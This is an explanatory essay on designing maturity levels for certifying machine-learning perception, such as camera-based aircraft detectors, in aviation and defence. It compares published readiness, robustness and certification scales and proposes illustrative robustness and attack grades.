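# Designing a maturity model for certifying machine-learning perception in aviation and defence

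## Learned perception, airworthiness and the idea of a maturity level

A learned perception system uses a model trained on examples to turn data from a sensor, such as a camera, infrared imager or radar, into detections, classes or positions. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, often millions of them, are learned from data rather than set by an engineer's equations. Before such a system may fly in a role that affects safety, an authority has to accept evidence that it works, which can range from one average score on test images to years of monitored service. A maturity model organises this evidence into ordered levels, each defined by what a developer must have shown before an assessor awards it. No aviation or military authority appears to have adopted one for the robustness of learned perception, so the candidate levels R0 to R5 in later sections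 are illustrative and drawn from published work.

### Training and testing a camera that detects aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. One substitute is a camera with a trained detector. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) presents a public test bed for this task, which the industry calls detect-and-avoid. At each time step, the camera takes an image, the detector draws a box around any other aircraft (the "intruder"), and the system passes the intruder's position to a controller, which selects a climb, a descent or no change.

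The examples came from X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator. Smyers and colleagues rendered 72,000 images, divided equally among six kinds of weather, three aircraft types and the surroundings of four American airports. The simulator outputs the intruder's true position, so software can compute the correct box for every image and nobody has to draw it by hand.

Training a network means correcting it repeatedly. The network takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. A formula called the loss measures how far those boxes are from the correct one, and an optimisation program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Smyers and colleagues trained YOLOv8s, an off-the-shelf detector with 11.2 million parameters, in this way, without anyone writing down what an aircraft looks like. They went through their data 100 times, which took 73 hours on one graphics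 card.

A network of that size can fit accidental features of its training images, so its score on those images is poor evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Developers therefore split the data into three sets. They fit the parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the size of the network, and keep a test set aside until the end. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set and that developers never see it, because a team that repeatedly tunes its model against the same test images will end up fitting those too.

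Detectors are usually scored on precision (the share of reported aircraft that are really there) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the detector reports). Lowering the confidence required to report an aircraft normally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, and mAP is its mean over object classes. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least a required amount, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The required overlap is 0.5 for mAP@0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages results over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

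### Why a good average can hide failure in haze

Recall over a whole test set is a weighted sum, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the recall in condition i and wᵢ is the share of test aircraft that appear in that condition. Suppose a detector finds every aircraft in five kinds of weather and none in haze. Its recall is 83% on a test set divided equally among the six conditions, but 98% on images from ordinary flying in which one image out of fifty has haze.

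Haze also lasts, so the average miss rate understates the danger. A camera takes many pictures of the same intruder, so scattered misses do little harm. If the detector misses one frame in ten at random, the chance that it misses ten in a row is one in ten billion. If it misses nine frames in ten in haze, that chance is 35%, even if we generously assume that each frame is an independent trial.

The physics is simple enough. In the standard scattering model, the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is

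I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. An aircraft's contrast against a foggy sky thus shrinks by the factor e^(−βd). Fog that halves the contrast at one kilometre leaves a quarter of it at two. It also removes fine detail, which, according to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), is critical for recognising small, distant objects.

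Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, measured how fog affects a detector for small drones. They added synthetic fog at ten strengths to clear-sky video, changing visibility while keeping the scene, target and correct bounding boxes the same. From clear air to the thickest fog, mAP@0.5:0.95 fell by 96%, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. A second model, trained partly on foggy images, scored up to 0.320 higher in fog and 9.1% lower in clear air, but also collapsed in the thickest fog. A developer choosing between the two on clear-sky accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that performs worse in fog.

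These figures do not carry over to an airborne camera. The video came from a turret on the ground, and the fog did not follow true distance but was thickest at the centre of the image, where the turret's operator kept the drone. The method of scoring each severity separately does carry over. Smyers and colleagues label every image with weather, region and time of day, which makes the same kind of scoring possible for aircraft.

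Glare from direct sun saturates part of the sensor, and the saturated pixels record nothing about what lies in that direction. The *AVOIDDS* images span 08:00 to 17:00, but all are from 1 January, so none shows the sun at its midsummer height. A test set drawn from them therefore could not reveal a weakness to glare from the sun at that height.

### Accuracy, generalisation, robustness, trustworthiness

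Accuracy, in the loose sense that covers precision, recall and mAP, depends on both the detector and the images used to test it. A more accurate detector is not necessarily safer. Smyers and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best model by the usual scores was not the best at its task. They therefore also test the detector in simulated encounters, where they measure how often the system raises an alert and count near mid-air collisions, defined as simultaneous separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

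Generalisation is the persistence of accuracy on new data. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, give it a mathematical form. Let r be the error over all possible data, which nobody can compute, and r̂ the error on the sample in hand. A generalisation bound is a guarantee of the type

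Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

in words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by no more than ε. The margin ε typically shrinks as the sample grows and widens as the model becomes more complex. Such bounds normally assume that future images come from the same source as the sample. A bound from clear-sky data is silent about haze.

Robustness is the ability to maintain required performance when inputs are disturbed, degraded or unusual. Vidot and colleagues concentrate on a narrower property they call adversarial robustness, which means that the algorithm gives the same output for all inputs within some region. A detector that never reports anything has this narrower property, since its output is the same in any fog, but it isn't robust in the broader sense because it doesn't perform as required.

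Trustworthiness is broader still, and no test on the network alone can establish it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework, in which trustworthiness covers the assurance of the AI itself, human factors and the mitigation of remaining safety risk. A detector might maintain its recall in any weather and still fail on human factors if its alerts reach the pilot too late to act on.

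### Certification in outline

EASA approves civil aircraft designs in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in the United States. Armed forces have their own airworthiness authorities. The company that seeks approval is called the applicant. The central requirement on the applicant, as Vidot and colleagues summarise the European text, is that systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For a camera, those conditions include haze and low sun, unless the operational design domain (the written set of conditions in which the system is to work) excludes them.

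Neither agency prescribes exactly how to prove this. Industry bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and EUROCAE write standards, and the agencies recognise some of these as means of compliance, which are methods they accept for showing that a design meets a legal requirement. For airborne software, the recognised standard is DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) treats it as an acceptable means but not the only one. An applicant may propose another, provided that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approves it for the product in question. Applicants could use this route to introduce a new kind of argument for a neural network, one product at a time.

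The analysis starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or gave wrong information without warning. They then assign each failure a severity class, which determines how often the failure may occur and the design assurance level (DAL, called "development assurance level" in many documents), a grade from A to E for the rigour of development. The probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes. The pairing of letters with severity classes follows the SAE standard ARP4754A, as Durand and colleagues reproduce it.

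| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | DAL | Target, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aeroplane | A | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | B | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or increase in crew workload | C | 10⁻⁵ or less |
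| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or increase in workload | D | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | E | None |

Small aircraft face less strict targets. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) starts from the historical rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility for light single-engine aeroplanes, about 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Failures of the aeroplane's systems accounted for roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁵. The FAA assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and divided the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁶ for each. The target tightens with the class of aeroplane, reaching 10⁻⁹ for commuter types. The software grade required for a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic also rises, from DAL C in the lightest class to DAL A in the commuter class.

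The severity of a perception failure depends on what the aircraft does with the output. For light aeroplanes, the FAA rates the loss of a display that only informs the pilot about traffic as minor, because the pilot remains responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. If an uncrewed aircraft uses the same detector as its only means of seeing traffic, a missed intruder can lead to a collision.

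Engineers once found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for complex systems. Developers instead follow a disciplined process, with more rigour required when a failure would be more severe. The DAL sets that rigour, so the table does not imply that DAL A software fails once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning from DO-178C that the level to which a team develops software does not give it a failure rate, and that a safety assessment cannot use the level as it would use the measured failure rate of a hardware part. Measuring such a rate directly would be infeasible anyway. The paper reproduces a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 in which a claim at the standard's highest level, with 99% confidence, requires 4.6 billion hours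 of failure-free operation, or about half a million years on one machine.

Learned perception fits this arrangement badly. DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to lines of code and to tests, and, as Durand and colleagues explain, nobody can trace a requirement to one parameter among millions. They propose instead to treat the network as a closed box, much as engineers do when qualifying hardware, and to estimate its probability of failure over the whole operational design domain. Daniels and Tudor distrust such estimates for software in general. Their opponents hold that a program fails predictably on a given input, but that the input arrives by chance. This seems the better description for a camera, since weather and traffic arrive by chance. Two of Daniels and Tudor's conditions still apply, because the estimate holds only for the version tested and only if the mix of conditions in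 service matches the mix in testing. Durand and colleagues also report EASA's view that the estimate is necessary but not sufficient.

### Where maturity levels come from

Engineers have long used graded scales for qualities that they cannot assess with a single measurement. Watts Humphrey and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Capability Maturity Model from the late 1980s. The US Department of Defense, which funds the institute, wanted a way to judge its software contractors. The model grades organisations on five levels, from those whose success depends on the efforts of individuals to those that measure and keep improving their own processes. Technology readiness levels are older. NASA began with a seven-level scale in the 1970s and later extended it to the nine levels now in general use. These run from the observation of a basic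 principle, through a prototype that works in a relevant environment, to a system proven in actual missions.

Designers of a maturity model must decide what it grades and what evidence is needed to move up a level. The Capability Maturity Model grades an organisation on evidence about its practices, so a company at the top level can still deliver a detector that fails in fog. Technology readiness levels grade a technology on evidence of successful demonstrations. A detector could reach most of these levels on clear days alone if its developers counted clear air as the relevant environment, and a single successful demonstration provides little information about the detector's failure rate.

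For learned perception, a maturity grade should apply to one trained model, in one function of one aircraft, under stated conditions, rather than to a company or a technology. Retraining can change all 11.2 million parameters of a detector like the one in *AVOIDDS*, so the old model's grade is weak evidence about the new one. The rule for moving up a level is harder to write. A higher level has to require a different kind of evidence, not merely more of the same. Ten times as many clear-sky images would give a more precise estimate of the detector's average performance but leave its behaviour in haze as unknown as before.

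## Published scales for machine learning and what each one grades

### Six levels of robustness

The published scale closest to a robustness maturity model is in *AI Maintenance*, by Chen and Das of IBM (2023). They argue that a trained model needs regular inspection and repair, as a car does, and they borrow the format of their six levels from the scale for self-driving cars.

Level 0 is a model from ordinary training, with no further work on robustness. A Level 1 model keeps working when its data shift naturally, as when a traffic-sign classifier receives images with a different sky behind the signs. A Level 2 model withstands the worst case of a single risk, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model fail. Level 3 extends this to several selected risks and Level 4 to all known risks together. At Level 5, robustness also reflects human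 values and feedback from users, and the system adds new kinds of robustness automatically.

Chen and Das expect that a fixed, representative test set will usually be enough for Level 1. From Level 2 upwards, an assessor also has to search for inputs that make the model fail, since a fixed set of images may not contain the worst input.

Above that step, the levels rise mainly by the number of risks covered, which makes them hard to award. Chen and Das set no figures for the strength of a disturbance or for the accuracy that must survive it. A developer could claim Level 2 by showing that a detector withstands every brightness shift up to 1%, and Level 3 by showing that it also withstands a slight blur. Another detector that withstood haze thick enough to halve an aircraft's contrast, but had no evidence about any other risk, would stay at Level 2. Level 4 is also unstable, because a newly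 published attack adds to the known risks and can lower the grade of a detector that has not changed. Level 5 is hard to reconcile with certification, because an authority approves one tested version, and a system that keeps adding to its own robustness soon becomes a different one.

The scale also uses a single sequence of levels to grade robustness to both natural conditions and attackers. An airliner's camera encounters haze far more often than an adversary, and success against one is weak evidence of success against the other. Finally, the levels cover only the model, so adding a second sensor that catches what the camera misses does not raise the grade.

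Chen and Das wrote for AI in general. The preprint literature appears to contain no robustness maturity model specific to aviation or defence, although a company or ministry may have an unpublished one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) is among the closest matches. It treats robustness as one of the main challenges for certification but does not appear to divide it into levels. It does identify a disturbance unrelated to weather. A model's parameters can change slightly when engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer, which can change its behaviour.

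### Readiness, from first idea to service

Readiness scales, which track how far a project has progressed from an idea towards use, are much more common. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) lists separate scales for algorithms, manufacturing, human use, commercialisation, data and machine learning. *RAIL* (2026) presents an automatic classifier of AI readiness.

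In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted NASA's approach for teams that build machine-learning models. They consider the full spacecraft process excessive for most of this work and propose a lighter one with ten levels. A panel reviews the project at each level. At Level 0 the panel is the head of the research team, while at Level 8 it represents everyone with a stake in the product.

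| Level | Stage | Main data and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Literature and mathematics; data optional |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulation; formal research requirements |
| 3 | System development | Similar data; prototype code with software tests |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Real, representative data from the intended use |
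| 5 | Machine learning capability | Completion of the checks planned earlier; handover from research to product team |
| 6 | Application development | Adversarial examples, alterations that should not affect the answer, data from other sources |
| 7 | Integration | Critical scenarios, a fixed reference data set, tests for faulty data |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Demonstration in final form; trial running alongside live operation |
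| 9 | Deployment | Monitoring for changes in data and performance |

Most of the robustness evidence comes at Level 6, and there is no general pass mark for it. Lavin and colleagues illustrate their record-keeping with a summary card for a brain-tissue classifier at Level 4. The card lists accuracy above 97% on five main types of brain cancer, with a warning that this figure assumes images from exactly the same sensors as in training. An aircraft camera would need a similarly useful warning. But the definition of Level 4 does not depend on the 97%, so a reader cannot infer the error rate from the level alone. The "flight-ready" label for Level 8 is also figurative. Tests at that level include giving a new version to a few users first, which is normal for a website but harder to defend for a collision-avoidance system.

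Two of the rules would suit a model for aviation. The first gives a system the level of its least mature part, so a system with a Level 6 detector stays at Level 6 even if everything else is finished. The second sends a deployed version back to Level 7 or earlier after any change. For learned perception, Level 7 is one step too high, because a retrained detector could repeat the integration tests without repeating the Level 6 robustness checks.

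An annex to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency report, adapts the same scale for military use, also with Levels 0 to 9. The working group cites the original version, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), and much of the annex follows the 2021 paper almost sentence by sentence. It also refers to a "Methods section" that it does not have. The two schemes should therefore not count as independent support for each other.

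The TAID Working Group made some substantive changes. Military reviewers take part from the early levels. Developers also have to divide the endless range of possible situations into scenarios, justify their choice of critical and borderline ones, and analyse the risk of those they leave untested. A team that never tested its detector in haze would have to explain the omission in writing. The group also replaced the adversarial examples that Lavin and colleagues list among the data for Level 6 with "negative scenarios", and it covers attacks in a separate part on testing tools. As the scale is worded, a defence project could reach the top level without anyone having attacked its model.

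The scale by Hobbs and colleagues comes closest to a model developed within the defence sector. It came from a forum of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. It grades autonomy in space, such as a spacecraft that docks by itself, on two axes. One axis, readiness, runs from 1 to 9 and covers assurance, context, implementation and operations. Level 6 requires tests with normal and abnormal inputs, Level 8 adds stress tests for plausible abnormal situations, and Level 9 requires successful missions in several programmes.

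A separate nine-level scale grades trust. The system must be acceptable and understandable first to its designer, then to a tester, then to an operator, and at the top level to the whole community of operators, both in easy conditions and in those known to cause errors. Hobbs and colleagues interpret high trust combined with low readiness as overconfidence. Pilots could easily become overconfident in a traffic detector if they had used it only in clear air.

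Neither axis includes an error rate. The criteria also appear to contain a mistake. The implementation criterion for Level 7 repeats the one for Level 3 word for word, including the phrase "early prototypes", although Level 6 already requires code that meets every flight standard. An assessor who applied the text literally would accept less finished code at Level 7 than at Level 6.

Readiness levels can also be used to schedule other evidence, as *HUCAN* does for air traffic management. The paper is by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the Italian aerospace centre CIRA and the consultancy Deep Blue. It pairs the ordinary technology readiness levels with human readiness levels, which describe how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. The schedule addresses the risk that a project may deal with data integrity and explainability early on, then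 have no formal requirement to return to robustness until an authority finds the gap.

Their remedy is a cycle that a project repeats as its design matures. The team lists conditions that vary, from normal sensor errors to extreme weather, and builds scenarios in which these cause harm. It then assesses the design in up to ten areas, including safety, security and liability, and decides whether to revise it or move up a level. A toolbox lists 15 methods and when each is useful. For instance, failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail, is useful at technology readiness levels 3 to 6.

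The toolbox contains no methods for learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model and its data. Lanzi and colleagues left them out because others had recently developed many, and they refer readers to that work. In what they call a preliminary comparison of EASA's guidance with the procedures of SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, they also found no direct counterpart to learning assurance in SESAR's procedures. An air-traffic project could therefore advance on both readiness scales without anyone checking whether its training images include haze. The scenario step might still reveal the omission, but only if someone lists haze as a condition.

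### A certification score from 0 to 100

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, combine the evidence about a system into a single number. Their test case, Air Sight, is a YOLOv8 detector that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a reconnaissance aircraft. They place it at DAL D.

Automated checks and human reviewers give each activity a score from 0 to 100. A weighted average of these yields a score for each of four processes, and a second weighted average yields the total. With development first, then verification and validation, quality assurance, and configuration management (the control of versions and changes), the sum for Air Sight is

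S = 0.30 × 78.2 + 0.35 × 90.0 + 0.20 × 52.5 + 0.15 × 61.5 = 74.7.

The total falls into one of five confidence levels: Insufficient below 60, Limited from 60, Moderate from 70, Strong from 80 and Optimal from 90. Air Sight is rated Moderate.

Averaging lets a strong result offset a weak one. The quality assurance score of 52.5 would be Insufficient on its own, and it would decide the whole system's grade under Lavin and colleagues' rule that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. The problems behind the score were serious for a perception system. Monitoring showed that the detector was encountering vehicles or conditions missing from its data, and users had trouble interpreting its output in complex, fast-changing scenes.

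Robustness testing makes up a quarter of the verification and validation score, and so only 8.75% of the total. Air Sight scored 92 for robustness. A zero would have lowered its total to 66.6, which is still above the Insufficient band. A system with zero for robustness and full marks everywhere else would score 91.25, placing it in the Optimal band, which Sridhar and colleagues associate with maximum reliability.

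The band also depends on the weights, which Sridhar and colleagues adjust to the type of system and its context. Swapping the weight of quality assurance with that of verification and validation would lower Air Sight's total to 69.1 and its band to Limited, with no change in the evidence.

A component score also doesn't measure performance. When Sridhar and colleagues added random noise to the validation images, recall was 75%, so the detector missed one vehicle in four. They judged the loss relative to clean images to be minimal, which may be right, but readers could not infer that miss rate from the score of 92 for robustness testing. The data set scored 80 for quality, although some of its records lack the lighting or weather details needed to calculate recall separately for conditions such as haze.

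Sridhar and colleagues publish the component scores beside the total and limit the method to functions whose failure does little harm. They also say openly that they exclude adversarial tests. Setting a minimum score for each component would remove much of the difficulty, but it would make the average nearly redundant.

### EASA AI Levels and the human's role

Before scoring Air Sight, Sridhar and colleagues classify it separately by criticality, autonomy and complexity of the model. For autonomy they use the EASA AI Levels. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, bases these levels on the relationship between the system and its human user:

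- **Level 0, non-decisional information automation.** The AI supports the automatic gathering and analysis of information, with no direct interaction with a user and no link to decision-making.
- **Level 1, augmentation and assistance.** The AI helps people to acquire information, analyse it or make decisions.
- **Level 2, cooperation or collaboration.** The AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
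- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The AI may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time.

Suppose three aircraft carry identical copies of one traffic detector. In the first, the detector draws a box on a display to help the pilot look for traffic, which is Level 1. In the second, it triggers a climb automatically while a pilot supervises, which is Level 2. The third aircraft is uncrewed and avoids traffic without human intervention, which is Level 3. All three copies miss the same intruders in haze, and if retraining doubled their recall in those conditions, the three AI Levels would not change.

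The AI Level still affects how much evidence an applicant needs. EASA wants assurance effort to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, so a system with more authority will usually need stronger evidence of robustness. The level itself is not that evidence. A supplier who advertises "Level 3" perception is describing how much authority the system is meant to have, but a buyer could easily mistake this for a claim about reliability. Hobbs and colleagues draw the same distinction for spacecraft, where autonomy levels define the roles of people and machines, while readiness levels define technical maturity.

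### Five things that levels can measure

One detector can have very different grades on different scales. For example, a company with excellent development processes might be at the top of the Capability Maturity Model. Its detector might be at readiness Level 8 because it has been demonstrated in its final form, and have EASA AI Level 3 and a demanding DAL because it is to be an uncrewed aircraft's only means of avoiding traffic. All four grades could be correct while the detector remains at Level 0 for robustness because it has been demonstrated only in clear air.

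| What the scale grades | What rises from level to level | Example | What a high grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Progress from idea to use | Levels 0 to 9 of Lavin and colleagues | How often the detector fails in haze |
| Robustness | The disturbances under which the model keeps working | Levels 0 to 5 of Chen and Das | Whether the aircraft stays safe when the detector does fail |
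| Automation | The authority that people hand to the system | EASA AI Levels 0 to 3 | Whether the system performs well enough to hold that authority |
| Criticality | The harm that a failure could cause | DALs, from E up to A | How likely the failure is |
| Organisational capability | The discipline of the developer's processes | Capability Maturity Model, levels 1 to 5 | Whether this particular model works |

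## A candidate set of levels and the rules for awarding them

None of the published scales connects a detector's measured error rate to what happens to the aircraft when the detector fails. The candidate levels R0 to R5 make that connection in steps, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The levels are illustrative, and no authority has adopted them.

In the table, a perturbation set is a precisely defined family of input changes, such as every brightness shift up to a stated limit. A runtime monitor is a function that checks inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response when they look wrong.

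| Level | Claim | Evidence | Who checks it | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The detector is accurate on average | One score on a set of test images | The developer | Test images turn up in the training data |
| R1 | The developers have defined the operating conditions, and their data cover them | A written operational design domain, with a count of images for each part of it | A reviewer from outside the development team | The aircraft meets conditions missing from the data |
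| R2 | Error rates stay within agreed limits in every condition, natural disturbances included | Miss and false-alarm rates with stated confidence, from unseen data | A separate team that holds the test data | Error rates in service exceed the limits |
| R3 | Even the worst case within named disturbances is acceptable | A mathematical bound for each perturbation set | A specialist who repeats the analysis | Someone finds an input inside the set that breaks the bound |
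| R4 | The aircraft stays safe despite the remaining errors | Analysis and tests of monitors, other sensors and fallback manoeuvres | System safety assessors from outside the perception team | A failure occurs that the analysis left out, or the aircraft starts to use the output differently |
| R5 | The evidence stays valid in service | Monitoring records, investigations of failures, re-tests after changes | The airworthiness authority or its delegate | Monitoring stops, or conditions drift beyond agreed limits |

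The traffic detector that finds every aircraft except those in haze reaches R0 because its average score is good. For R1, the developers must decide whether the aircraft carrying it may fly in haze and, if so, collect hazy images. The detector would then fail at R2, because its recall in haze is zero. The developers could retrain it, or exclude haze from the operational design domain and claim R2 for clear air only, provided that the aircraft stays out of haze.

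### Why the levels come in this order

R1 comes before R2 because an error rate means little without a specified mix of conditions. This detector's recall could be 83% or 98%, depending on how common haze is.

R4 in turn needs the error rates from R2, broken down by condition. Suppose haze occurs in 2% of encounters, and the camera misses every intruder in haze and none elsewhere. The designers add a second sensor that misses 5% of intruders overall. If the two sensors failed independently, both would miss the intruder in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of encounters. But if the second sensor misses half of all intruders in haze, both miss the intruder in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of encounters, ten times as many. A designer who knew only the two overall miss rates could not tell which case applied.

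R3 fits the sequence less well. One uncrewed aircraft might have measured error rates and a reliable monitor that turns it away whenever the image loses contrast, but no bound on its detector's worst case. Another might have a bound for every brightness shift up to 5% but no monitor. On a strict ladder, the first stays at R2 and the second reaches R3, although the first is probably safer in haze.

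Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, takes the same view of monitors. If engineers have significant confidence in a conventional monitor, they may need less confidence in the learned component. They still need some, because a system that spends most of its time in a safe state is of little use. Dstl's safe state is stationary, but an aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its fallback manoeuvre needs its own evidence.

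R3 and R4 both build on R2, but R4 does not depend on R3. R3 needs R2 because a proof that small disturbances cannot change the output is worthless where the output is already wrong. Placing R3 below R4 is a convention, and its main merit is that it prevents developers from using a monitor as an excuse to leave an unstable detector unexamined.

### A single ladder or a profile

An alternative is to grade each kind of evidence separately and publish all the grades as a profile. NASA has done this for computer simulations since 2008, under a standard it wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the standard's credibility scale, which grades eight factors from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. The factors include validation against real data, uncertainty in the results and the qualifications of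 the people involved. The overall score is the lowest of the eight grades, and reports to decision-makers must show the factor grades beside it. Early drafts used a weighted average, but NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced it with the minimum in the final review.

The choice between the two can reverse a decision. Suppose an assessor uses NASA's range of 0 to 4 to grade three detectors proposed for the same uncrewed aircraft:

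| Detector | Conditions and data | Measured errors | Worst case | Containment by the aircraft | Service | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 2, detector A passes on its average grade but fails on its lowest. Failing it is the better verdict, because nothing in the aircraft is known to contain its errors, so a missed intruder could lead directly to a collision however good the training data were. The average also ranks A above B, even though B's lowest grade is higher than A's.

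Averaging also has a mathematical flaw. The grades are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be worth the same as the step from 3 to 4. An assessor who thought the early steps mattered most could relabel the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 4, 8, 9 and 10 without changing their order. The averages of A and B would become 7.6 and 8.2, putting B first even though the evidence had not changed. B's lowest grade, by contrast, stays higher than A's under any relabelling that preserves the order and keeps the two grades distinct.

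Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, made this objection to an index that combines the readiness of a system's technologies with the readiness of the connections between them. In his example, where both are rated on scales that run up to 9, the least mature technology is at level 6 and one connection is at level 1, which he says could be a serious problem. The index is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a manager could not tell from that figure that work on a connection had barely started.

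His conference slides are polemical, and they reproduce a reply from Brian Sauser, one of the index's developers, who wrote that it had worked well as a management tool for all of his group's customers. That may be true, but it does not defend the arithmetic. Kujawski (2013) repeated the criticism in a journal article, *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, and called such operations on ordinal data meaningless.

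Practitioners have had trouble with the index too. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology readiness levels at 40*, interviewed staff at seven organisations that use readiness levels, from NASA to Google. A team at John Deere, the farm machinery maker, had tried the index on one project and abandoned it because the mathematics did not work.

The lowest grade also has a weakness. Detector C, the aircraft detector with no worst-case bound, has a lowest grade of 0, the same as A's, despite its good monitor. An engineering manager at the oil company BP described a similar case to Olechowski and colleagues. New valves that nobody had tested under the sea were at level 3, which lowered an entire blowout preventer to level 3 and alarmed senior managers. A quick test in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to level 5.

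Setting a required grade for each kind of evidence solves most of this. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, an early NASA proposal by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, separated required from achieved levels, and the final standard recommends a similar comparison. For the uncrewed aircraft, an authority might require grade 3 for containment, grade 2 each for data, measured errors and service, and nothing for the worst case. B and C would pass and A would fail. The authority would have to defend its decision not to require a worst-case bound, but the decision would be visible.

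NASA has kept the profile. According to *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, by the engineering software vendor ESRD, the current standard recommends charts that show each grade on its own axis. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the standard's handbook. The standard still covers models and simulations rather than the certification of airborne detectors, so it is a precedent only for the format. For learned perception, the profile is a better basis for a decision than the single R level, which works as a short label for the profile.

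### A separate grade for deliberate attack

Like average recall, the average miss rate gives little weight to a rare condition. Suppose a certain paint pattern always makes the detector miss an aircraft, but only one aircraft in ten million has it. The pattern then adds 10⁻⁷ to the natural miss rate. An attacker who knows about the pattern will paint it on every aircraft, and the miss rate becomes 100%. Under attack, the miss rate is the highest the attacker can cause instead of the weighted average, and no amount of data on natural frequencies is enough to estimate it.

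Attackers can also interfere before the aircraft flies. Dstl warns that someone who alters a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in very specific circumstances. Tests in haze, rain and low sun would probably never trigger it, so a detector with a backdoor could pass them and earn R2.

Deliberate attack therefore has its own illustrative grade. At H0 there is no threat model, or written account of who might attack and how. At H1 the developers have tested the system against a list of known attacks. H2 requires testing by independent attackers who adapt to the defences, and H3 requires evidence that the aircraft can contain the effects of a successful attack. A civil camera might hold R4 and H0, making clear that nobody has examined attacks on it. Because the grades are separate, a newly published attack may lower the H grade without affecting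 the evidence about haze.

*End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales, argues that the border between safety and security is loose for AI, because a changed input can cause a wrong output whether an enemy or the weather changed it. This objection is correct for the evidence at R3. A proof that covers every brightness shift up to 5% holds regardless of what caused the shift, so a developer can use it for both grades. Measured error rates don't transfer this way, because they depend on how often nature produces each input.

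### Rules for award and withdrawal

**A level belongs to one model version, one function and one set of conditions.** A complete entry might read: "R2, H0; model 3.1 with camera type K; display of traffic to the pilot; daylight, visibility above 5 km." Thales holds that engineers can establish a system's validity only for its intended use. NASA applies a strict version of this rule to readiness levels. According to Olechowski and colleagues, a component has level 9 only if it has flown in the identical configuration and environment, and it drops to level 5 if its configuration changes, even if the environment doesn't.

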